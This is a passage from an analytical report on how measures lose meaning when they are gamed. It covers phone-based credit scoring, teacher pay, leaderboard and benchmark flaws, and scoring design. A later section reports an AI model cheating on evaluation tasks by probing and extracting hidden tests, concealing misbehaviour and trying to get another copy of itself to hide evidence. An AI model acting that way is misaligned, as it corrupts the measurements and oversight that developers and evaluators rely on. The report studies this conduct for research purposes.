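Under the standard rule's weight on texts sent, for example, a person with a gaming ability of 1 should send about 11 fewer texts and gain 4.5 cents. A person with twice that ability should gain 9 cents, and the scorer can't tell her from someone who naturally sends fewer texts. The robust rule puts about a quarter as much weight on texts, which reduces the first person's gain to a third of a cent, because a lower weight both discourages gaming and makes each text count for less. Calls are much harder to change, so the robust rule barely changes their weight.

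### What happened when people saw the rule

In the last phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if their phone use made them look like, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person. Some were paid under the standard rule and others under the robust one. Some saw the exact payment for each behaviour and could try out different amounts on a calculator, while others learned only what the app was trying to predict. A week of phone use can't change someone's income or intelligence, so any response to the payments was gaming.

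People who didn't know the rule often guessed wrong. Only 38.5% of their estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% among people who could see the rule. Many of these changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

The researchers measured each rule's error as the square root of the average squared difference between people's payments and what they would have received based on their true characteristics.

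| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Income: standard rule | $3.55 | $3.68 |
| Income: robust rule | $3.53 | $3.48 |
| All outcomes: standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| All outcomes: robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Across all eight outcomes, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. An organisation that switched to the robust rule at the same time as it disclosed its rule would see its error rise by 9.3%. Both percentages are relative to the standard rule's error when secret. Relative to its own error when secret, the robust rule's error rose by 11%. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier draft, reported similar increases of 23% and about 8%.

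When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the other rule's across all outcomes, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

The 23% figure should not be taken as typical. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they chose outcomes partly because the two methods gave different rules for them. This favours outcomes that are easy to game. Some outcomes were themselves records of phone use, such as how many texts a person had sent in her first week. A rule that predicts past texting presumably rewards texting, which is the easiest behaviour to change.

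The appendix also repeats the comparison without people whom the researchers had already paid to change a behaviour in the rule. In that sample, disclosure didn't raise the error of either rule. But the standard rule's error under secrecy rose from $3.78 to $5.12, although the exclusion removed only 14% of observations. That estimate also has a large standard error, so a few unusual cases may be responsible. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule still did better, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68. The evidence that the robust rule beats the standard one is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular increase in error from disclosure.

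In some cases, the phone data also predicted so poorly before anyone gamed them that there was little accuracy to lose. Ten features of phone use together explained only 2.6% of the variation in income, and paying everyone the same amount would have increased the error by about 1%. The researchers attribute the weak predictions to a small sample of fairly similar people observed for a short time.

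The method had to account for differences in gaming ability. When the researchers left the unexplained part of those differences out of their model, it predicted which disclosed rules would do badly no better than a model that assumed nobody would respond. This is some of the best evidence that measures lose their meaning among real people in the way Frankel and Kartik's model describes.

The researchers used the measured costs to simulate a scorer that ignores gaming and keeps retraining its rule. The scorer's error came close to that of the robust rule after about four rounds, then rose again. For intelligence, the error ended up higher than before any retraining.

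Few organisations could run an experiment like this before setting a rule, so the researchers also asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to guess how Kenyans would respond. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of changing each behaviour, but a rule based on them still achieved about four fifths of the simulated improvement for income. It made almost no difference for intelligence, where there was little to gain. The income result suggests that knowing roughly which behaviours are easy to change may be enough to improve a rule.

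### Mistaking the measure for the goal

Participants in the phone experiment knew that sending fewer texts would not make them rich. People in organisations may be less clear about the difference between a measure and its target. Accounting researchers use the term *surrogation* for the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal. For example, a manager responsible for customer satisfaction may come to think that the survey score is customer satisfaction.

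In experiments reported in *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler had people make decisions as managers. Participants tended to choose whatever raised the measure, even when another choice served the company's strategy better. Paying them on a single measure strengthened this tendency, but the increase was smaller when they were paid on several measures of the same strategy.

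The tendency persisted after the researchers removed the incentive, and even when they changed it so that pursuing the measure cost participants money. Economic models of gaming predict that the tendency would stop in these cases, but a teacher who has come to believe that marks are the same thing as learning has no reason to stop drilling her students when her bonus ends.

Choi and colleagues suggest that people unconsciously replace a hard question, such as whether a strategy is working, with an easier one, such as whether the number went up. Jeremiah Bentley (2019) found evidence of another process in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation through Narrative Reporting*. In his experiments, people first distorted their decisions to earn the reward and then changed their beliefs about the measure, perhaps to feel consistent. Letting them explain their decisions in writing reduced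 both effects. People may therefore start by knowingly gaming a measure and later come to believe sincerely in what they are doing.

Surrogation may not even require rewards. Paul Black and colleagues (2021) report in *Surrogation Fundamentals* that people began to surrogate just from learning that a measure existed, although they knew it would count no more than other measures towards their pay. Surrogation can therefore produce inflation, severance or harm without anyone intending to game the measure. A school head who believes that marks are the same as learning could cancel music lessons without thinking that pupils had lost anything. If the education authority shares that belief, it will see no need for a comparison measure that might reveal the mistake.

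These were short laboratory tasks, and it is unclear how much of the gaming in real organisations begins this way. In a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article, Michael Harris and Tayler used the idea to explain what happened at Wells Fargo, where managers had let a count of products stand in for long-term relationships with customers. The explanation is plausible for the executives who set the quotas, but much less so for employees who invented email addresses for their customers, since they must have known that no relationship existed.

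### Stakes, time and imitation

All of these experiments had modest stakes. Participants in the phone experiment typically earned $3 or $4 a week when they could see the rule, and no teacher in either trial risked losing her job over the results, as some teachers in Chicago did. People have less reason to look for clever ways to game a score when little depends on it.

They also had little time to find them, since each phone challenge lasted less than a week. To limit learning, the researchers never gave anyone a secret challenge for an outcome after she had seen a rule for it. Real borrowers can keep experimenting. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report of a swindler who spent several months studying how a digital lender approved loans, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared.

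Gaming methods also spread once someone has found them. A publisher is unlikely to publish a book of exam tricks for 50 Kenyan schools, but might well publish one for a whole country. Small trials therefore tend to understate how much gaming a permanent, nationwide scheme would produce.

Short trials can also understate improvement, because teachers can start drilling pupils immediately but may need years to become better at teaching. In *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (2012), Muralidharan followed pupils in Andhra Pradesh who had spent all five years of primary school under the individual bonus. They outscored the control group by 0.54 standard deviations in maths and 0.35 in language, and by 0.52 in science and 0.30 in social studies, which were not rewarded. The shared bonus raised scores much less over the same period. Five years should have been long enough for teachers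 to learn to game the tests, but the gains in unrewarded subjects suggest that gaming was not the main reason scores rose. However, the bonuses were small, so the result may not hold where teachers' jobs depend on the scores.

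## Does the same account fit AI developers and AI systems?

AI developers face much higher stakes than the teachers in Kenya and Andhra Pradesh, because a good result on a well-known benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) attracts customers, investors and press attention. They can also prepare for the same benchmarks again with each new model. Here the developers are the scored, whoever runs the benchmark is the scorer, and the target is how capable or useful a model is outside the test.

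### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by votes. A visitor types a request, sees two unnamed models' answers and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents. Visitors can ask anything, so developers can't simply memorise the questions.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that developers had another way to raise their scores. The site let some of them test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs.

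Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions raises a score partly through luck. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each copy's score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the model's true level. If the versions differ, the developer also gains by picking the one that visitors like best.

Singh and colleagues tried both on the real site. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 points either way, so two pairs are too few to show how large the advantage usually is. The researchers also simulated the advantage but report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing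 20.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread of scores the researchers chose arbitrarily, and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that any developer may test many versions, under a policy public since March 2024.

The operators also argue, correctly, that the gain from luck fades as new votes arrive. In the example with 27 copies, the winner's lead of 20 points would shrink to 10 once it had received as many new votes as old ones. But new votes don't remove the gain from picking the version that visitors prefer. LMArena regards that gain as a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the target is what visitors like, but a version that wins votes through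 a friendlier tone has not improved if the target is accuracy.

Developers also receive the requests that visitors send to their models, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models whose weights anyone can download together received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks.

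When a model improves a lot on one test and little on others, its score on that test is usually inflated. LMArena replies that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how much the Arena score itself would rise. Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product.

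### Exposure, faulty tests and copying

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in 2024, consists of 500 problems taken from open-source software projects. A model receives a bug report and the code from before the repair, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

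One reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't ask for. The figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that the model had struggled with. Still, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. Such faults lower scores without anybody gaming the test.

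The other reason was that developers train models on public code, which includes the repairs that the benchmark asks for. OpenAI probed models from three companies (its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash), and all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks. This exposure can even help a model pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning.

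Exposure inflates scores, but it isn't always a response to being scored. A developer that collects all the public code it can find will pick up the answers even if it has never heard of the benchmark. A developer that knows the answers are in its training data and leaves them there is gaming the benchmark. OpenAI's method can't distinguish these cases, because the model would have memorised the repair in both. The research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, so the criticism doesn't come only from OpenAI.

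OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation, as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 to be broken, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are.

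These faults can lower or raise scores, because some tests reject correct work and others check so little that an unfinished repair can pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed all the sound tasks and no broken ones would score 70%. To reach 80.3%, it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

Copying a known solution is closer to deliberate gaming. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026. Some models had found the correct solution in a project's record of past changes and copied it. When the firm replaced the benchmark, OpenAI's coding agent rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook one of Anthropic's, which had 73. The old benchmark may have ranked the two wrongly. But the change removed the faulty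 tests as well as the opportunity to copy, so the new ranking doesn't show how much difference the copying made.

### Selection without gaming

A measure can also fail when nobody responds to it, because a scorer selects too strictly. Suppose the quality of the entries to a competition follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One entry in 100 has a flaw that adds 5 to its score and nothing to its quality, perhaps because it triggers a bug in the scoring program. No entrant knows about the bug. The correlation between score and quality is about 0.9, so the measure looks good.

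| Cut-off | Share of all entries selected | Share of selected entries with the flaw | Mean quality of selected entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.5% | 2% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 6% | 1.43 |
| 2 | 3.3% | 31% | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1.1% | 88% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.84% | 99.6% | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.50% | Nearly all | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.16% | Nearly all | 1.53 |

At a cut-off of 2, the scorer accepts the best 2.3% of sound entries and almost every flawed one. At 4, it accepts about 3 sound entries in 100,000 but any flawed entry with a quality above −1. Raising the cut-off from 2 to 4 therefore lowers the mean quality of the selected entries from about 1.65 to 0.30. Above 4, the mean rises again, because nearly all the remaining entries are flawed and the better ones score higher.

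No entrant changed anything, so this is not severance as defined earlier. But someone who noticed how poor the winners were could easily suspect them of cheating. AI developers face the same problem whenever they generate many candidate models or answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

### What happens at the highest scores

The recovery above 4 depends on the flaw never adding more than 5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that, in general, the result of very strict selection depends on how often the gap between measure and target is extremely large (the tail of the discrepancy).

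Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the cut-off is 10. The worst entry needs a discrepancy of at least 10 to pass, and the best needs at least 9. Whether quality still matters depends on how much rarer a discrepancy of 10 is than one of 9, and on how far passing scores exceed the cut-off.

If the discrepancy is normally distributed, extreme values become rare so quickly that the best entry is far more likely to pass than the others, and its advantage grows as the cut-off rises. If the discrepancy is exponential, that advantage is the same at every high cut-off, and all entries that pass exceed the cut-off by the same amount on average. Raising the cut-off further then neither improves nor reduces quality.

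The result is worse with a power-law discrepancy, which produces enormous values more often. Suppose the chance of a discrepancy above *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*⁴. The best entry is then 52% more likely than the worst to pass a cut-off of 10, but only 4% more likely to pass a cut-off of 100. As the cut-off rises, the average quality of the selected entries eventually falls back to the average of all entries. Among the entries that pass, the worst even score higher on average than the best. A discrepancy that exceeds some minimum averages a third more than that minimum, so with a cut-off of 10, the worst entries that pass score 13.3 on average and the best score 13.

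If quality has a heavy tail, the outcome depends on whether its tail is heavier than the discrepancy's. When quality produces extreme values more often than the discrepancy does, the top scores are excellent evidence of quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when a measure's correlation with the goal is 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% could be counterproductive, and that even at 0.99 the limit is 14%. These limits apply to particular heavy-tailed discrepancies between measure and goal. In the competition with the scoring bug, the correlation was also about 0.9, but stricter selection kept improving quality until only about the top 5% remained.

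They also simulated a recommendation algorithm that shapes its user's tastes. The measure of satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction but underestimated how much past recommendations would change the user. Of 100,000 settings, the one that scored highest on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the best setting gave 56,539. The simulated user is a simple formula, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

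These results mostly assume that the discrepancy is unrelated to quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. When quality and the discrepancy are normally distributed and quality varies more, stricter selection always raises quality, by an amount that depends on how the two are related. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the discrepancy 0.25. At high cut-offs, the mean quality of selected entries is about 80% of the cut-off if the two are unrelated. With a covariance of +0.2 it falls to 73%. With a covariance of −0.2 it rises to 94%, because good entries tend to have a lower discrepancy and so have to be better to pass.

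In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed case, poor entries tend to have the largest discrepancies, and strict selection drives quality towards its minimum. Surprisingly, a somewhat thinner tail makes this happen faster. Doubling a high cut-off divides average quality by four if the tail's shape parameter is 3, and by eight if it is 4, which means a thinner tail. How the discrepancy relates to quality can therefore matter as much as how large the discrepancy is. They leave it to future work to find out how common heavy tails are in real measures.

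### Goods that the measure leaves out

A measure can also fail because it omits something valuable. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a system that maximises a proxy covering only some of the features people care about. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses more of them. They prove that if the optimisation settles, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted feature and raise the proxy by spending the freed resources on a measured one. The theorem would not apply if an omitted good came free with a measured one, for instance if pupils learned science just by learning to read.

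People don't necessarily end up worse off when the omitted features are driven to their minimum, since the gains elsewhere could be larger. To show harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that no feature can keep falling forever while the others make up for it within the available resources. They then prove that true value falls below any given level if some omitted feature can fall far enough.

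The philosopher Sven Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted feature may not be able to fall far enough. In his example described earlier, the school that started with 2 units of each kind of performance ended slightly better off because its performance in untested subjects could not drop below zero. The condition is too strong because it rules out any scale of value with a worst possible level, yet neglecting music can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad a school can get.

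Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible outcome that reduces that feature to its minimum is worse than the starting point. The school that started with 3 units of each meets this condition, but the school that started with 2 of each does not. Losing all its performance in untested subjects would leave the first school worse off, however well it did in the tested ones.

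This condition is more plausible, but it assumes much of what the argument needs. The condition is that losing the omitted feature completely would be worse than doing nothing, and by the theorem, maximising the proxy does lose it completely. Neth acknowledges that the results concern only the long run and leave out strategic interaction. They therefore fit a system that pushes a fixed measure to its limit better than they fit a contest between a scorer and the people it scores.

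Even a small error in a proxy can keep a system from reaching its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that gives a little credit for a step on the way to the goal, much as the token leaderboards gave credit for using AI. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 100 points, but the system then needs about 200 moves before it can try again, so it averages about 0.5 points a move. If the proxy also gives 5 points for every move spent at the intermediate step, the system scores highest by staying there for ever and never reaching the goal.

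### When the system itself raises the score

People at the company make the choices when a developer tests 27 versions of a model, but a model that copies a solution during a test is gaming its own score, possibly against its developer's wishes. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, showed how badly this kind of gaming can disrupt a measurement.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task ruled out. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected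 answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run on the same testing software.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how those attempts count:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
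| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

None of the three ways of scoring cheating shows how many tasks the model could have solved honestly. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if the scorer discards those attempts. The first figure is correct only if the model could have solved none of the five honestly, and the second only if it could have solved them all. The third is correct only if it would have solved the same share of them as of the other tasks. In METR's case, discarding the attempts also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

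METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. In effect, these served as comparison measures, although OpenAI supplied some of the scores and they could be inflated too.

### What carries over from people

Much of the earlier analysis applies to GPT-5.6 Sol without any claim about what goes on inside it. People in Nairobi gamed a rule much more accurately when they could see the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol could sometimes discover its own scoring rule by searching its surroundings, and METR saw it reason about the test environment.

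Exploits that take little effort matter for models too. Honest work takes longer on a harder task, but reading a hidden answer may not, so the incentive to cheat should be greatest on the hard tasks that are most useful for measuring ability. The gaps in METR's data on long tasks are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

AI models also differ in how much they cheat, just as people differ in their ability to game a measure. A scorer that accepted every apparent success would partly rank models by their readiness to cheat. Scores lose information in the same way in Frankel and Kartik's model, and this could happen even if every developer wanted an honest result.

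The account of stakes fits AI systems less well. A developer gains customers from a high score, but a model receives no bonus for doing well in an evaluation. The closest equivalent is its training, in which the developer strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. If cheating earned reward during training, the model could keep cheating in a test where nothing depends on the result, just as Choi and colleagues' participants kept pursuing a measure after the payments stopped. In that case, lowering the stakes of the test would not remove the behaviour.

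### Separate goals and intent

In Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, the adversarial variant requires another party with goals of its own. AI developers qualify, but researchers disagree about whether AI systems do. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, is often described as producing an agent whose goal is to maximise reward. By that description, a model that cheats is pursuing its score much as a teacher pursues a bonus.

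In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) reject the assumption that training produces a system that satisfies its objective. A model has limited capacity and learns from a limited sample of situations, and training stops before it finds the best solution. For example, a program trained to recognise insects may learn to look for leaves, because the insects in its training pictures were usually sitting on them. By the same reasoning, a coding model may have picked up a habit of making tests pass without having the goal of scoring well. A model with the habit and a model with the goal could cheat in the same way on familiar tests but behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

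Maier and colleagues argue that continued optimisation of general-purpose AI could lead to a loss of human control, and that developers therefore need to limit it. They consider it plausible that stronger optimisation will by default make a system's behaviour worse by its developer's own standards. The mathematics supports a weaker claim. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results show that the outcome can be harmful, useless or good, depending on the tails of the error distribution. Not knowing how heavy those tails are in a real system is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that they are heavy.

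Whether models intend to cheat is also disputed. METR defines cheating only by what the model does, and this report defines gaming the same way. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some cases may reflect confusion about what the task allowed. Concealment is harder to explain as confusion. METR reports that the model concealed misbehaviour and, in incidents OpenAI disclosed, tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. This suggests that the model had some representation of what its overseers would object to, though not necessarily a lasting aim of its own.

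METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misconduct was so easy to see, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But the amount of misconduct overseers detect is itself a measure, and training could lower it by teaching models to hide what they do. METR therefore says it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less. It credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, because such training would give the model a reason to disguise its intentions there. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

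## What keeps a measure informative once people know it?

GPT-5.6 Sol could cheat on some of METR's tasks because it found out what the hidden tests contained. The obvious remedy is to hide the scoring rule better. In the Nairobi experiment, the standard rule was more accurate when the researchers kept it secret.

### Keeping people guessing

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea of making a measure unpredictable to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they didn't know which part the exam would cover. Bevan and Hood also used the example of an exam in 2004, when they called for more randomness in how the government assessed English hospitals.

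In Ederer and colleagues' model, a worker has two tasks, and only she knows which one she finds easier. The scorer wants reasonable effort on both. If the scorer announces how much each task counts, she puts too much effort into the easier one. An *opaque* scheme leaves her uncertain how much each task counts until she has done the work.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between arithmetic and science. An hour of arithmetic raises the arithmetic mark by 3 points, and an hour of science raises the science mark by 2. Other teachers are better at science, and the authority can't tell who is who. If it pays each teacher the average of the two marks, this teacher does ten hours of arithmetic and earns 15. If it tosses a coin at the end of term and pays for only one subject, her options are:

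| Hours of arithmetic and science | Pay if arithmetic counts | Pay if science counts | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| 5 and 5 | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 4 and 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A teacher who doesn't mind risk still teaches only arithmetic, because that has the highest average. A moderately cautious one might spend five hours on each subject, which still leaves her with a gamble between 15 and 10. A very cautious one spends four hours on arithmetic and six on the other subject, which guarantees her 12. The coin therefore works only on people who dislike risk, and they need compensation for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues identify conditions in which opacity is worth this extra risk, and some in which it removes the entire loss from not knowing which task each worker finds easier.

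There is less evidence on how well opacity works. The American magazine U.S. News publishes the exact weights in its law school rankings. Some schools responded by admitting fewer full-time students, which raised their average entry scores, or by creating temporary jobs for their graduates. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would reveal fewer key details of its method, but it was still publishing the weights in 2013. The signal suggests the publisher thought openness encouraged gaming, but the case doesn't show whether secrecy would reduce it.

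Secrets also tend to leak, as Hardt and colleagues warned. David Manheim writes in *Building less-flawed metrics* that managers may reveal a hidden measure if they are judged by the same results. Secrecy works best for a measure used once and then replaced, such as the questions in a yearly exam. Even then, pupils whose schools know what the examiners usually ask have an advantage.

Another option is to announce the possible measures at the start but choose their weights after everyone has finished. The scorer can then ignore a measure that people have obviously gamed, but can also favour friends. Manheim suggests committing in advance to draw the weights at random at the end of the period, which removes that discretion. People may still see the draw as unfair, and random weights will match the scorer's priorities less closely than carefully chosen ones would.

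Secrecy can also conflict with the law. In the European Union, people have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In one case, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the credit agency had to explain how it had used her data in terms she could understand, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It let courts and regulators decide how far trade secrets limit that right.

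A useful explanation tells a rejected applicant what to change, and so also tells her what to game.

### Putting weight where gaming does least damage

A borrower who learns that her credit cards were too close to their limits can pay off some of her debt. She can also spread the same spending over more cards, which raises her score without making her more likely to repay. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2019) asks how a credit agency should weight several features when borrowers can distort all of them, some more easily than others.

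The lender in the model sees only the agency's score and offers whatever terms fit its best prediction. Frankel and Kartik's lender could improve its decisions by committing to rely less on the score, but this lender can't commit to that. Halving every weight wouldn't help the agency, because the lender would notice that the new scores understated the differences between borrowers and would respond more strongly to each point. But the agency can shift weight from one feature to another, which the lender can't undo without seeing the features.

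In Ball's main example, each of two features equals the borrower's reliability plus a random error, and reliability and both errors have a variance of 1. People differ twice as much in their ability to game the second feature as in their ability to game the first. Ball's assumptions give the following results, where an error of 1 is what the lender would get by offering everyone the same terms:

| Rule | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Average squared error |
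|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before anyone gamed | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
| Lender sees both features | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Lender sees only the best score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Lender can commit to a rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

Most of the improvement comes from putting less weight on the second feature, which the lender would do anyway if it saw both. Hiding the features barely helps in this example. The differences among the last three rows could be larger with other numbers, but here the agency's main job is to find out which feature people differ most in their ability to game.

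Under the best score, the lender would want weights of 0.335 and 0.289 if it could suddenly see the features, so the agency is giving the first feature more weight than the data justify and the second one less. Ball shows that, when the errors are unrelated, the features can be ranked by the cube of the standard deviation of a feature's error divided by the standard deviation of people's ability to game it. The features with the lowest ratios lose the most weight relative to what the data would justify. These tend to be accurate features that a few people can game much better than everyone else. If every feature has the same ratio, hiding the features doesn't help.

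Ball assumes that the score is a weighted sum and that gaming ability is unrelated to reliability. The model also requires that lenders not see the features, but many real lenders look at the full credit report as well as the score. Adding randomness to the score doesn't help in this model because the borrowers don't mind risk, so they have no reason to hedge as a cautious teacher would.

### Letting some failures pass

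A regulator that tests cars has to pass or fail each one. If results are hard enough to fake, it can raise the pass mark above the true standard, as in the example where a mark of 70 admitted exactly the applicants with true scores of 60 or more. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out what to do when faking is so easy that even the strictest possible mark won't deter it.

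In their illustration, each car has a margin between −3 and 2, and any car at 0 or above meets the standard. A pass is worth 1 to the manufacturer. Making a car's margin look *d* points higher than it is costs γ*d*/(1 + *d*), so a higher γ makes every fake more expensive. The most accurate test gives these results:

| γ | Margin the car must show | Cars that meet the standard | Cars just short of it | Cars one point short |
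|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | All pass | None pass | None pass |
| 1.3 | 2 | All pass | 13% pass | 2.5% pass |
| 1 | 2 | 80% pass | 13% pass | 5% pass |

When γ is 1.3, a manufacturer whose car is one point short would have to spend 0.975 to fake a margin of 2. If the regulator always failed honest results that are one point short, the manufacturer would gain 0.025 by faking. The regulator can remove the reason to fake by giving those honest results a 2.5% chance of passing, which lets through one in forty of these bad cars instead of all of them.

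When γ is 1, that approach alone would let through too many of the worst cars. The regulator therefore lowers the chance of passing for everyone, including cars that meet the standard, so that very dirty cars have nothing to gain from faking.

The test relies on manufacturers of acceptable cars cheating too. With γ at 1.3, a manufacturer whose car has a margin of 0.5 spends 0.78 to make the margin look like 2. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best test always involves it. They judge a test only by the accuracy of the regulator's decisions, so the manufacturers' wasted spending doesn't count against it. A real regulator would also struggle to defend passing some failing cars at random and expecting manufacturers of good cars to exaggerate. The model also assumes that the regulator knows how much faking costs, and that the cost depends only on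 the car's real and faked margins.

If faking involves no effort or risk, no test of this kind provides any information. Hiding instructions to an AI reviewer in a paper comes close to this. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the scorer then has to detect the falsification. If the scorer can see how much someone has faked, it can mark the result down accordingly, which helps most when faking involves little effort or risk.

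### When a cleaner measure brings more gaming

A scorer can also redesign the measure so that gaming raises scores by less, for example by removing exam questions that reward technique. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that removing only some of the opportunities for gaming can increase it, depending on whether the scores set prices, such as wages or interest rates, or rank people for a fixed number of places.

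In an invented example, a pupil's mark equals her ability plus *e* times her exam technique, where *e*, the test's *exposure* to gaming, is the number of marks a unit of technique is worth. Ability and technique are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1 before anyone starts drilling.

Employers pay each pupil what they expect her ability to be. Ability accounts for 1/(1 + *e*²) of the variance in marks, so employers pay that much for each extra mark, which measures their *trust* in the test. One more unit of technique adds *e* marks and so raises her wage by *e*/(1 + *e*²). If she considers the effort of *a* units of drill equal to *a*²/2 in wages, she does *e*/(1 + *e*²) units.

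A university with a fixed number of places takes the pupils with the highest marks, however little it trusts those marks. Drill helps a pupil by moving her up the ranking, and how far she moves depends on the marks she gains relative to the spread of everyone's marks. This ratio is *e*/√(1 + *e*²) for each unit of technique. Suppose a rise of one standard deviation is worth 1 to her.

| Exposure *e* | Trust | Drill when marks set wages | Drill when marks decide places |
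|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

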